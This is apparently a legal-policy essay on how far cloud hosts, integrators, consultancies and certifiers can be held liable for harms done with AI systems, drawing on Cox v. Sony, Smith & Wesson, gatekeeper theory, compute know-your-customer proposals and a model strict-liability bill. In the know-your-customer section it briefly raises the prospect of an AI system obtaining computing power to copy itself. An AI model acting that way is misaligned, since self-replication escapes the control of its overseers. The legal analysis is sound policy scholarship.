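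A 2005 federal law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, bars most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. It makes an exception for a maker that knowingly violated a law on selling guns, which can include helping a dealer make an illegal sale. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged such help. The Court had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the makers knew it. But under federal criminal law, a person who aids and abets a crime must take part in it and want to bring it about.

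Kagan contrasted the gun makers, which had sold to honest and crooked dealers on equal terms, with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court had upheld in 1943. Direct Sales sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. That was at least 300 times as much morphine. The company gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

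The manufacturers also sold through independent distributors, not directly to dealers. Mexico did not name the crooked dealers or explain how the manufacturers would have identified them. This part of the reasoning could protect an infrastructure provider that sells to an integrator and has never dealt with the deployer.

*Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, a 2025 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, criticises the distinction between acting and failing to act. A driver who hits a pedestrian has failed to brake, yet nobody would call that inaction. Whether conduct counts as action depends on the baseline it is compared with. A company that has long sold to everyone can present a sale to a wrongdoer as business as usual, while an individual who sold a gun to the same person would have no such record to point to.

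The criticism seems partly right. Selling a gun is an act, even when the company has been selling to crooked dealers for 20 years. But Kagan also relied on what the makers didn't know, and the criticism doesn't affect that part of her reasoning. This creates an odd incentive for AI companies. Because equal treatment is a good defence, a cloud company that gives a troubling customer extra attention may put itself in a worse legal position than one that ignores the customer, unless the attention is clearly meant to stop the harm.

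### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies used the firm MarkMonitor to detect illegal copying of songs and trace it to particular internet connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, more than 200 a day.

When Cox received infringement notices, it warned subscribers, then temporarily suspended their service, and after 13 notices it could cut them off for good. It told the Court that warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement reported to it. Sony pointed out that Cox had permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in the period, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found Cox liable for wilfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 a work. An appeals court ordered damages to be recalculated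 but upheld Cox's contributory liability, the copyright version of secondary liability, because Cox kept serving subscribers it knew were infringing.

On 25 March 2026, in the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine justices ruled for Cox. Thomas wrote for seven of them that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringing. A copyright owner can prove this in two ways:

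- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement, as the file-sharing companies in *Grokster* (2005) did when they marketed their software as a tool for it.
- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's own Betamax video recorder passed this test in 1984, because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later.

Cox discouraged infringement, and people use the internet for many other things. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it was not enough to make Cox liable.

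Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought Thomas had drawn the rule far too narrowly. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third way to prove liability. In her view, a court can infer intent from knowledge when a defendant acts despite being substantially certain that the act will lead to the wrong. For example, someone who hands over a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, has intentionally aided the shooting even without wanting it to happen.

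Cox lacked that kind of knowledge because each notice identified a connection, and Cox could not tell who had done the copying. One connection might serve a family, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, a university hall of residence or a regional internet company with thousands of customers of its own.

Sotomayor also wrote that, under the majority's rule, a company could without risk sell an internet connection to a man who said he needed it because his last provider had cut him off for piracy. A 1998 law protects internet providers from liability if they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Providers now have little reason to want that protection, and Cox's own lawyer conceded at oral argument that it would no longer do anything. Thomas replied that the 1998 law only created defences and did not make anyone liable.

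Sotomayor's approach seems better for hosted AI. The information gap that protected Cox from liability is much smaller when a provider has a contract with a single business customer and a complaint names that customer. Under Thomas's rule, reading the complaint would not affect the provider's liability. Thomas's rule is more predictable, though, and a provider can apply it without first deciding which complaints are true.

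### AI companies after Cox

After the Cox decision, the major record labels quickly dropped similar suits against Verizon and Altice, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Vs. Copyright Script Gets a Rewrite* (2026). By July, publishers led by Advance Local Media had joined other plaintiffs in dropping contributory claims against AI companies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026). Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) explains that these claims became much harder because the majority apparently rejected an older test, under which a defendant was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

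But both AI companies whose motions to dismiss led to reported rulings lost those motions. The more relevant ruling for infrastructure providers concerns NVIDIA, the chip maker, which also supplies the NeMo Megatron Framework, a software toolkit for building language models. Three authors alleged that the toolkit included scripts that automatically downloaded and prepared The Pile, a large collection of text containing pirated books. NVIDIA (2026) replied that the toolkit was a general-purpose platform and that the authors, like Sony, were complaining only about knowledge and inaction.

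On 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory infringement claim against Nvidia go ahead but dismissed a vicarious infringement claim, which the plaintiffs may try to plead again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* stresses that the ruling covers only allegations and focuses on the scripts, not the toolkit as a whole. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit* reports that the judge described the scripts as allegedly having "no other purpose" than to speed up infringement.

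If other courts examine one function at a time, the protection for general services becomes much narrower, because a cloud platform with many lawful uses may contain a template or script that has none. NVIDIA can still reasonably argue that a script that downloads all of The Pile may have a lawful use, because much of The Pile did not come from pirated books.

The other ruling concerned MiniMax, a Chinese developer whose Hailuo service generates videos. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. alleged that MiniMax encouraged infringement. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, its promotional clips featured the studios' characters, and it sponsored tutorials on producing videos such as Spider-Man kissing Supergirl. On 22 May, a federal judge in California found claims of both direct and secondary infringement plausible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer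 Advances* (2026). The allegations closely resemble those in *Grokster*, so this is a fairly easy case for inducement liability.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has asked a judge to throw out the studios' contributory infringement claim, arguing that it did not encourage anyone to infringe. The parties were still filing arguments in July, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

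### How far the three rulings reach

None of the three decisions directly controls a suit over an injury that an AI system caused. Most such suits rely on state tort law, on which state courts have final authority. Those courts may find the Supreme Court's reasoning persuasive, but some of it applies to these suits much better than the rest.

*Cox* seems the hardest to apply to AI companies. Thomas was reluctant to extend liability because the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. State judges created aiding and abetting liability themselves, so that reason does not apply to them. *Smith & Wesson* involved criminal aiding and abetting, and Congress had passed the law at issue specifically to stop suits like Mexico's. No comparable law gives AI companies immunity.

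*Taamneh* is the most useful to defendants, because Thomas presented his reasoning as a summary of the common law and drew on old state cases from Kentucky, Wisconsin and Maryland. But he too was interpreting a federal statute, and he relied on criminal cases, a shift that a writer in Lawfare noted at the time. The *Restatement*'s civil rule does not require the helper to want the wrong to succeed, and Thomas acknowledged that the criminal and civil rules might differ. Jackson warned in a separate opinion that the general principles Thomas identified "do not necessarily translate to other contexts".

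The rulings also deal only with liability for someone else's wrong. A host that carelessly let one customer's agent into another customer's files would have committed its own wrong, and selling hosting to everybody would not help its defence.

These cases offer much less protection to advisers and integrators than to cloud companies. Thomas listed "advising" among the acts that can make someone an accomplice. Because a consultancy writes its recommendations for one client and an integrator connects a model to one deployer's systems, neither can easily claim to be indifferent to what its client is trying to do.

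### Banks that ignored warning signs

Banks have made the general supplier's argument for decades. The Court in *Taamneh* cited a 1978 ruling, *Monsen v. Consolidated Dressed Beef*, for the point that without a culpability requirement, banks could become liable for all their customers' crimes just by processing routine transactions. Courts in many states, including Florida's, go further and require that the bank actually knew of a customer's fraud, so warning signs alone are not enough.

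In *Lerner v. Fleet Bank* (2006), the federal appeals court in New York considered a lawyer's investment fraud, which he ran through accounts that were supposed to hold clients' money. Cheques on those accounts kept bouncing, but the banks did not report them, although state rules required it. The court held that these facts did not show that the banks knew of the fraud, so the aiding and abetting claim failed. It let a negligence claim continue, because the bounced cheques could have obliged the banks to make inquiries about accounts that they knew held other people's money.

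In *El Camino Resources v. Huntington National Bank* (2013), the plaintiffs had financed nonexistent computer equipment for a company called Cyberco. Staff at Huntington, Cyberco's bank, became suspicious and asked the company to take its business elsewhere, but the bank kept handling its money in the meantime. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati, applying Michigan law, ruled for the bank because even strong suspicion did not amount to the knowledge required for liability. The ruling is more informative than one on a complaint would be, because the plaintiffs had already seen the bank's internal records.

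These cases favor cloud companies. Banks must monitor accounts for signs of crime, and cloud companies usually have no similar duty. If a bank with a monitoring department can miss a fraud without becoming an accomplice, a host without one should be even less likely to become one. As in *Garcia*, though, a company benefits under this rule from not looking further. *Lerner* suggests that negligence law can make some companies liable despite not looking, but usually only where the bank had special reason to protect the person who lost money, and American courts seldom find that banks owe a duty to strangers.

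### Section 230

Infrastructure providers may have another defence in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The section covers web hosts as well as social networks. In *Ricci v. Teamsters Union Local 456* (2015), a federal appeals court used it to reject a defamation claim against GoDaddy, which had hosted a union's newsletters.

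Whether section 230 protects the host of an AI model depends on who provided the chatbot's words. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing it. A developer whose model composed the words probably qualifies. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in 2023 at the oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the companion case to *Taamneh*, but the Court resolved *Gonzalez* without interpreting the statute.

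A company that only rents out the machines has a better claim to protection under section 230 than the model's developer, because it neither trained the model nor chose to put it on those machines. Section 230 could therefore protect the host but not the developer in the same lawsuit. A managed service such as Amazon's Bedrock is a harder case, since Amazon selects and runs the models. Courts often ask whether the defendant materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Running someone else's model unchanged probably isn't a material contribution, but training it further for a particular customer might be. No court appears to have decided whether section 230 protects a company that merely hosts a model.

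Section 230 also does not apply to intellectual property claims, so Cox could not use it against Sony. It covers only claims that treat the defendant as a publisher. It might help the host of a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions, though plaintiffs would answer that they were suing over the product's design. It would do little for the host of the benefits agency's agent, because the claimants object to the agent stopping their payments, not to anything it published.

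### When would the cloud company lose its protection?

In the benefits case, the cloud company runs the claims-checking agent on standard terms. As long as the company knows nothing about the errors, a claim that it aided the agency would fail under any of these approaches.

Suppose a legal aid office then sends the company 200 tribunal decisions, each restoring a payment that the agent had wrongly stopped. This is better information than Cox had, because the company knows exactly which customer is involved and a tribunal has confirmed each error. A judge who applied Thomas's rule from *Cox* would still dismiss the claim. A judge who preferred Sotomayor's approach might let a jury decide whether the company was substantially certain that more valid payments would stop. The agency's errors would still have to amount to a legal wrong, which is harder to show if the agency corrects them on appeal.

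Whether the service was tailored is harder to settle because judges have used the word in two senses. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway meant that Google had adapted its services to one customer's needs. In *Cox*, Justice Thomas meant a service with no substantial lawful use. A cloud company that reserved capacity for the agency and configured the system to meet the state's security rules would have tailored its service only in Conway's sense. Even a custom module for stopping payments has a lawful use, since agencies have to stop paying invalid claims. The company would meet Thomas's definition only if it built something like a module that picks out the claimants least likely to appeal, which would be no use to an agency honestly looking for invalid claims.

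The cloud company is more likely to lose its protection if it behaves like Direct Sales. After reading the tribunal decisions, it might offer the agency a discount for processing more cases a day without a caseworker's review, or switch off a safeguard that all its other customers have to use. Either would be special treatment for a customer that it knew was harming people. A fee for each payment stopped would look even worse, because the company would earn more from every wrongful refusal and could no longer argue that it had nothing to gain from the harm.

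## The view that intermediaries should have a duty to check their customers

Courts have mostly protected banks that ignored warning signs about a customer, and a cloud company that never looks at what its customers do would probably get the same protection. Some economists and lawyers think this gives firms the wrong incentives. They want the law to require certain intermediaries to check their customers, and to penalise those that don't, whether or not they knew about any particular wrong. This is usually called gatekeeper liability, because it falls on firms that could have denied a wrongdoer something it needed.

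In the benefits case, such a duty might require the cloud company to ask what the agent was for before hosting it, or the integrator to keep the agent switched off until it had passed tests on old cases. A firm that skipped the step would be liable for the resulting harm, and the claimants would not have to prove what anyone at the firm knew. After *Taamneh*, American judges are unlikely to create such a duty for hosts, so it would probably have to come from a legislature or a regulator.

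### Kraakman's four conditions

In *Gatekeepers*, the standard account of gatekeeper liability, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of a wrong but might have prevented it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

The case for making intermediaries check their customers starts from the limits of punishing wrongdoers directly. A fraudster with $50,000 in the bank loses the same amount whether the judgment is for $1 million or $100 million, so the larger penalty adds no deterrence. The state could try to catch more fraudsters instead, since, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. But investigators are expensive and arrive late, whereas an accountant has already seen the books and can stop the fraud by refusing to sign them.

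Kraakman thought that gatekeeper liability was likely to work only under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent the misconduct.
3. The gatekeeper can prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather go elsewhere.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

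The first two conditions are fairly easy to meet for AI. A criminal who rents computing power under a false name may be impossible to find. A state agency is easy to find, but it may have little to fear from the people it harms because it is immune from suits for damages. On the second condition, Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, criticise courts and lawmakers for assuming that market pressure would make online platforms police bad actors voluntarily. A platform has some reason to protect its own users, who might leave, but much less reason to protect people outside its network. The 1,000 benefits claimants are outsiders of this kind, since they did not choose the cloud company and cannot take their business elsewhere.

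Spier and Van Loo also argue that platforms make money from bad actors' activity. This point applies less well to a cloud company that charges everyone the same rate, but their argument about outsiders doesn't depend on it.

The third condition is harder to meet because a customer refused by one host may be accepted by another, and a customer with its own machines can download an open-weight model and run it without a host. Whether the fourth is met depends on the kind of harm. Checking a name against a list of known criminals costs little, but finding out that a lawful agency's software misreads case files is expensive.

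Kraakman also distinguished between "bouncers", who turn wrongdoers away at the start, and "chaperones", who watch a client throughout the relationship. A cloud company that checks customers when they sign up is a bouncer. An integrator that spends six months inside the agency is better placed to be a chaperone. A chaperone would be much more useful in the benefits case, because the agency would have looked respectable in an initial check.

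### What a check is worth

Whether checking is worthwhile is partly a matter of arithmetic. For society as a whole, checking a customer pays when

p·d·H > c + (1−p)·f·L

where

- p is the share of customers who would cause harm
- d is the share of those customers that the check catches
- H is the harm each of them would do
- c is the cost of one check
- f is the share of honest customers whom the check wrongly refuses
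- L is the loss from each wrongful refusal.

The left side is the harm an average check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check plus the average loss to honest customers.

Suppose that 1% of customers would each do $5 million of harm, and that a check catches 80% of them. The check costs $2,000 and wrongly refuses 1% of honest customers, who lose $100,000 each. The expected harm prevented per customer checked is 0.01 × 0.8 × $5 million, or $40,000. The expected cost is $2,000 + 0.99 × 0.01 × $100,000, or $2,990. Out of 1,000 customers, the check stops eight of the ten harmful ones and turns away about ten of the 990 honest ones. It would break even if only about one customer in 1,330 were harmful.

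These numbers are invented, and the answer depends more on some than on others. The check would still be worthwhile if it refused more than a third of honest customers, because H is so large. But it stops being worthwhile if d falls below about 6%, and d may well be that low when the danger comes from an incompetent customer rather than a malicious one. In the benefits case, a cloud company that verified the agency's identity and asked about its plans would have learned that a real state agency wanted to check claims.

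A big cloud company also has a huge number of customers, nearly all of them harmless. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, the same check prevents an average of $40 of harm per customer and still costs about $3,000. An automated check could be worthwhile if it cost $5, caught 40% of the dangerous customers and refused only one honest customer in 10,000. It would prevent an average of $20 of harm per customer at a total cost of $15, including the cost of wrongly refusing honest customers. This calculation supports very cheap checks on everyone and expensive ones on the few customers who could do the most damage.

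The formula also assumes that a refused customer does no harm. If three-quarters of the harmful customers find another host, the benefit falls from $40,000 to $10,000, and the check breaks even when about one customer in 330 is harmful. This calculation illustrates Kraakman's third condition. The possibility that refused customers will switch hosts also gives regulators a reason to impose the same duty on every host at once.

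### What strict liability adds

A duty to check can take two forms. Under a negligence rule, a provider that carries out a reasonable check is not liable for harm caused by customers it misses. Under strict liability, it is liable for that harm however careful it was.

In the example, the check misses a fifth of the harmful customers, so a strictly liable provider that checks everyone still bears an average liability of p·(1−d)·H, or 0.01 × 0.2 × $5 million = $10,000 per customer. The cost of the check brings the total to $12,000. Under negligence, the same provider pays only the $2,000 for the check. Both rules give the provider a strong reason to check, because without checking it would be liable for an average of $50,000 per customer.

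In *Gatekeeper Liability*, Hamdani (2003) argues that gatekeepers will add the extra $10,000 to their prices. He points out that this may drive out only the clients who obey the law, instead of discouraging wrongdoers. A fraudster expecting to steal $1 million will pay another $12,000, but a small charity using a chatbot to answer its post probably won't.

The effect can compound. Of the 1,000 customers in the example, 10 are harmful. If half the honest customers leave because of the higher price, 505 customers remain and the harmful share nearly doubles to 2%. The provider's cost for the harmful customers it misses, spread over all its customers, rises from $10,000 to almost $20,000 per customer, so it raises its prices again and more honest customers leave.

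The size of this effect depends on whether the provider can tell risky customers from safe ones. Hamdani accepts that liability also induces gatekeepers to monitor clients and prevent misconduct, and a provider that learns more about its customers can charge the risky ones more. His argument also seems weaker for AI systems that cause harm by accident. A fraudster will pay a higher price because he knows what he will gain from the fraud, but a benefits agency that doesn't know its agent is faulty has no such reason to pay more than anyone else. A higher price might even be useful for such customers. If an integrator charged an extra $12,000 for agents that can stop payments, some agencies would choose agents that only draft letters, at no extra charge.

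Strict liability also strengthens a provider's reason to drop lawful customers. Suppose a tougher check catches 90% of harmful customers but refuses 10% of honest ones. Compared with the original check, it prevents another $5,000 of harm per customer but costs honest customers another $8,910, so society is better off without it. The provider will still choose the tougher check if it makes a profit of $5,000 on each customer, because it saves $5,000 in liability and loses only about $450 from the additional refusals.

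A negligence rule avoids this if the court correctly weighs the benefits of a tougher check against its burdens and decides that the original check was reasonable. Courts may well misjudge this, because they see the injured person but not the honest customers whom a tougher check would have refused.

The main argument for strict liability is that, under negligence, the victims of customers who got through the checks bear the $10,000 loss. Strict liability would compensate them and give providers a reason to invent better checks that no court would yet require. The strength of this argument depends on whether the provider is the right firm to bear the loss.

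### The cheapest cost avoider

Many economists would place liability on the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea around 1970. Its appeal is that this party will take the precaution if the law makes it pay for the harm.

People disagree about who could most cheaply have prevented a harm caused by AI. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a system that produces plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful about medicine, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. They suggest looking first at developers and deployers when a system fails unpredictably, and at the user when someone misuses it on purpose. They treat this as a starting point and note that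 people may also disagree about who ought to have prevented the harm.

The benefits case shows why the disagreement isn't only about missing data. Suppose one claims-checking agent in ten has a serious fault if nobody takes precautions, and a faulty agent does $5 million of harm, or $5,000 to each of the 1,000 claimants. The expected harm is $500,000. Four parties could reduce it, and the figures for each are again invented:

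| Party | What it could do | Cost | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to flag doubtful cases, with the cost spread over many customers | $2,000 | 20% | $98,000 |
| Integrator | Test the agent on old cases before launch | $50,000 | 80% | $350,000 |
| Agency | Have caseworkers review every stopped payment | $300,000 | 95% | $175,000 |
| Cloud company | Ask about the intended use at sign-up | $2,000 | 1% | $3,000 |

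The developer prevents the most harm per dollar, the integrator produces the largest net gain, and the agency prevents the most harm overall, so each could be called the cheapest cost avoider. The best result comes from having both the developer and the integrator act. If the developer acts first, $400,000 of expected harm remains, and the integrator's tests then remove $320,000 of it for $50,000. Together they produce a net gain of $368,000, more than either could achieve alone. Adding the caseworkers would prevent only $76,000 more harm at a cost of $300,000.

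In theory the law could make the integrator alone liable and leave it to pay the developer for better flagging. That works if the two can bargain. An integrator the size of Accenture might be able to, but a local software shop using the model on standard terms would have to take what the developer offered.

The cloud company is a poor candidate for cheapest cost avoider in this example, but not in every case. If a criminal group rented a machine to run thousands of scam calls, there would be no integrator or honest agency to take precautions, and the host might be the only party within reach. The cheapest cost avoider can therefore change from one harm to the next even though the companies stay the same.

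### When several firms check the same customer

Gatekeeper theory originally assumed a single gatekeeper. Tuch (2010), in *Multiple Gatekeepers*, objected that in business transactions lawyers, investment bankers and accountants all act as gatekeepers at the same time and depend on one another. AI supply chains also have multiple, interdependent gatekeepers.

Having more firms check the same customer is not always better. In the earlier example, the first firm's check prevents $40,000 of harm per customer. If a second firm's check independently catches 80% of what the first missed, it prevents another $8,000 and is still worth its cost of nearly $3,000. A third such check prevents only $1,600, which is less than it costs. If all three firms buy the same list of suspicious customers, even the second check is nearly worthless, because it misses the same people as the first.

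When firms share a duty to check customers, each may also assume that another is doing it. A host may think that the integrator has checked the customer, while the integrator trusts that the host would not have accepted a bad one. A law that creates the duty therefore needs to specify which firm checks what.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) adds two problems that would also apply to consultancies. Gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch, and they may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. Tuch doubts that anyone can prove to a sceptical policymaker that gatekeeper liability is better than punishing only the wrongdoer, because the case for it rests on many conditions that are hard to establish.

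Even so, he favours a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, who modelled it on the rules against money laundering. A gatekeeper would have to report suspected wrongdoing to a regulator, and if it did so in good faith, it would be immune from later suits arising from the information. Suspicion would be enough to trigger the duty, so firms would have less to gain from avoiding knowledge. They also wouldn't have to confront their clients or withdraw their services. American drug distributors have a related duty to report suspicious orders.

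Tuch's main worry, which is about the immunity, also applies to AI. Suppose the integrator reports that the benefits agency's agent seems to be stopping valid payments. If the immunity is narrow, the report may later help the claimants prove that the integrator knew about the problem, leaving it worse off for having reported. If the immunity is broad, the integrator can send one email to the regulator and go on maintaining a faulty agent without risk of liability.

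He would also encourage gatekeepers to share their suspicions with each other. For AI, this may matter more than reporting to the government, because some faults appear only when one firm's component is combined with another's. The developer might know that a model tends to misread scanned forms, and the integrator might know that half the agency's files are scanned forms, but neither would have reason to suspect a problem until they talked.

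### Firms that already police others

American regulators have been giving private companies duties of this kind for some time, mostly without using the word "liability". Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how four agencies made large companies responsible for supervising the businesses they deal with:

- The Federal Trade Commission made Facebook watch over app developers' handling of private data.
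- The Environmental Protection Agency, with the Justice Department, made BP audit the operators of offshore oil platforms.
- The Food and Drug Administration expects Pfizer and other drug companies to ensure that suppliers and outside laboratories follow its safety guidelines.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered American Express to monitor independent debt collectors and call centres for deceptive practices.

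The method is much the same in each industry. The company writes a right to inspect into its contracts, looks for violations, and puts pressure on firms that break the rules. Its main weapon is to stop doing business with them. Van Loo develops the point about liability in a companion article. It is widely believed that companies can escape responsibility for many wrongs by outsourcing the work, and Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that this is only part of the story. (Respondeat superior is the rule that makes employers answer for what their employees do at work.)

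These companies have an advantage over traditional gatekeepers, which are paid by the firms they check. Facebook once had to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices, and an auditor that refused to sign could lose Facebook's business. BP, by contrast, is usually the customer or an essential partner of the firms it inspects, and they depend on it.

In an AI supply chain, this suggests that the deployer should do more of the policing. The benefits agency pays the consultancy and the integrator, so it can demand test results and withhold payment until it gets them. If the consultancy and the integrator try to restrain the agency, they are, like an auditor, policing the client that pays them. A cloud company is also paid by the customers it would have to police, but it has more power than an auditor because an agency that has built its operations on one company's cloud can't move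 them quickly.

A power to cut off customers also needs some control. Van Loo warns that companies enforcing the law on the state's behalf may escape the checks that apply to regulators, such as public consultation on new rules and review by judges. He doesn't endorse this model, which he thinks is too new and understudied for firm conclusions. A cloud company that suspended the benefits agency because of a false complaint could leave people without payments, and they would have no obvious way to appeal against a private company's decision.

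### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

The most detailed proposal for AI borrows the banking rule that firms must verify who their clients are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that the US government impose similar duties on cloud companies that supply large amounts of computing power. At the time, no American cloud company had to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI computing. Microsoft had already suggested something similar.

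Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with national security. US export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese firm could rent the same chips over the internet. They opposed a blanket ban on renting because it would push customers towards suppliers outside American control. They also saw an advantage in renting, since a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time, while an exported chip can't be recalled.

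Under the scheme, the government would set a threshold for the total computing operations a customer uses. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert easily into operations, so they could apply the threshold without inspecting anyone's data. For customers above the threshold, providers would have to verify identity, keep records, look for signs of fraud and report anyone matching a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training became more efficient. It could also require providers to refuse particular customers.

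The threshold keeps costs down by limiting checks to a small group of customers. H in the earlier formula could be enormous for these customers, so even an expensive check on each would be worthwhile. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the interim figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a customer using chips that perform 10^15 operations a second would need almost 28 million chip-hours to reach it. Only a few companies train models on that scale.

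This also means the scheme would do nothing for the benefits claimants. Egan and Heim were writing about the development of powerful models and left the computing used to run finished ones for later work. Identity checks might more directly address a danger mentioned in one of their footnotes, that an AI system could try to obtain computing power to copy itself. A provider that had to confirm its customer was a real legal entity might stop such an attempt.

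The American government has tried to introduce such rules. President Trump issued an order on the subject in January 2021, and President Biden's 2023 order added reporting requirements specific to AI. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, cloud companies would have had to tell the government when foreign customers used computing power above certain thresholds. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed going further by requiring cloud companies and their clients to report on the development of advanced models, including the results of mandatory tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave.

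Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but not his own 2021 order. In March 2026 Curl and Rozenshtein described the status of know-your-customer requirements as "in flux".

Their objections to regulating through the cloud would apply to any revival. Developers could move to providers in other countries. Better algorithms could make it possible to build dangerous models with computing power below the threshold. Detailed tracking could expose trade secrets, and officials able to cut off computing could use that power against companies the government disliked. The last objection seems the most serious, because cloud companies' ability to act immediately, which makes them attractive gatekeepers, also makes abuse easier.

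A know-your-customer rule would not by itself compensate anyone. American courts usually let a victim rely on the breach of a rule only if the rule was meant to protect people like the victim. A rule written to keep computing power from foreign armies would therefore be little help to someone injured by a chatbot.

### Firms that certify AI systems

Some advisers are paid specifically to check. New York City requires an independent bias audit when employers use hiring algorithms, and the EU's AI Act gives a formal role to "notified bodies", accredited organisations that assess certain products before they go on sale. Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* summarises a 2026 working paper on these firms, which fall into three groups: auditors and law firms with established reputations, new specialist companies with technical expertise, and institutions given a role by an AI law. Most AI laws make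 using such firms optional, but Langenbucher expects demand for them anyway.

Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI assessors. An auditor of company accounts applies established principles, but AI researchers have not agreed on what "fairness" or "explainability" means. Curl and Rozenshtein mention at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible. AI laws are also vague and still changing. The public may read a certificate as a guarantee that a system is safe even if the assessor tested it for only one kind of bias, so assessors could face lawsuits they had no reasonable way to defend. Langenbucher thinks they would respond with excessive and inefficient checks.

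She also points out that new firms have no reputation to lose, which gives them a reason to hand out favourable certificates. This is a less convincing argument against liability, because the threat of paying damages might keep an assessor honest when reputation does not. That threat would fail only if the firm had too little money or insurance to pay. The vagueness of the standards is a better argument, because a strictly liable assessor would be guaranteeing a result that nobody can define. But it does not rule out liability for negligence, because a court can tell whether an assessor ran the tests it said it had run without first deciding what fairness means.

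Instead of strict liability, Langenbucher proposes that assessors publish their testing methods and standards in aggregate and give each client a short certificate or score. Accreditation rules would ensure that assessors were competent and independent. Clients would set up something like an audit committee to deal with the assessors, partly because programmers, lawyers and board members have trouble understanding one another.

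The independence requirement would be awkward for the large consultancies. Langenbucher notes that some firms in this market sell consultancy services, where clients expect little independence. If the consultancy in the benefits case also certified the finished agent, it would be assessing its own advice, and by reporting a bad result it would be admitting that the agency should not have followed that advice.

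## The view that the developer alone should pay, and the view that all should share

It can take years to find out what a cloud company knew or whether a certifier ran the tests it claimed to run, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Lawmakers could avoid that inquiry by deciding in advance who pays. Two proposals from late July 2026 would do this through strict liability, but they differ on which companies should be liable.

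### The model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a bill that any American state could adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would declare that developing, training and releasing frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, is an abnormally dangerous activity. Blasting with dynamite is already in this category, so a blaster pays for the damage however careful the work was. A frontier developer would be strictly liable in the same way, and could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own.

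The bill covers only catastrophes, which it defines as any of the following:

- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths and injuries from several incidents can count together if one developer's models caused them within 12 months.

The bill exempts deployers, integrators, resellers, cloud companies, users and universities, unless they are part of the same corporate group as the developer and under common management. Google would be exempt when it hosts Claude but not when it hosts its own models. The bill also excludes passive investors. A shareholder that helped decide when to release a model, as Microsoft allegedly did, would be liable only if it had "day-to-day managerial authority" over such decisions.

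The Future of Life Institute's summary *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that frontier development stays dangerous even with safeguards, and that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few laboratories have the evidence. It adds that developers use their contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. The bill would therefore void any other company's promise to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under it.

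The phrase "the developer alone" slightly overstates this view. If one frontier developer builds on another's model, both are jointly and severally liable, so victims can collect the whole loss from either. Exempt companies also remain liable under existing law, so victims could still sue an integrator for negligence.

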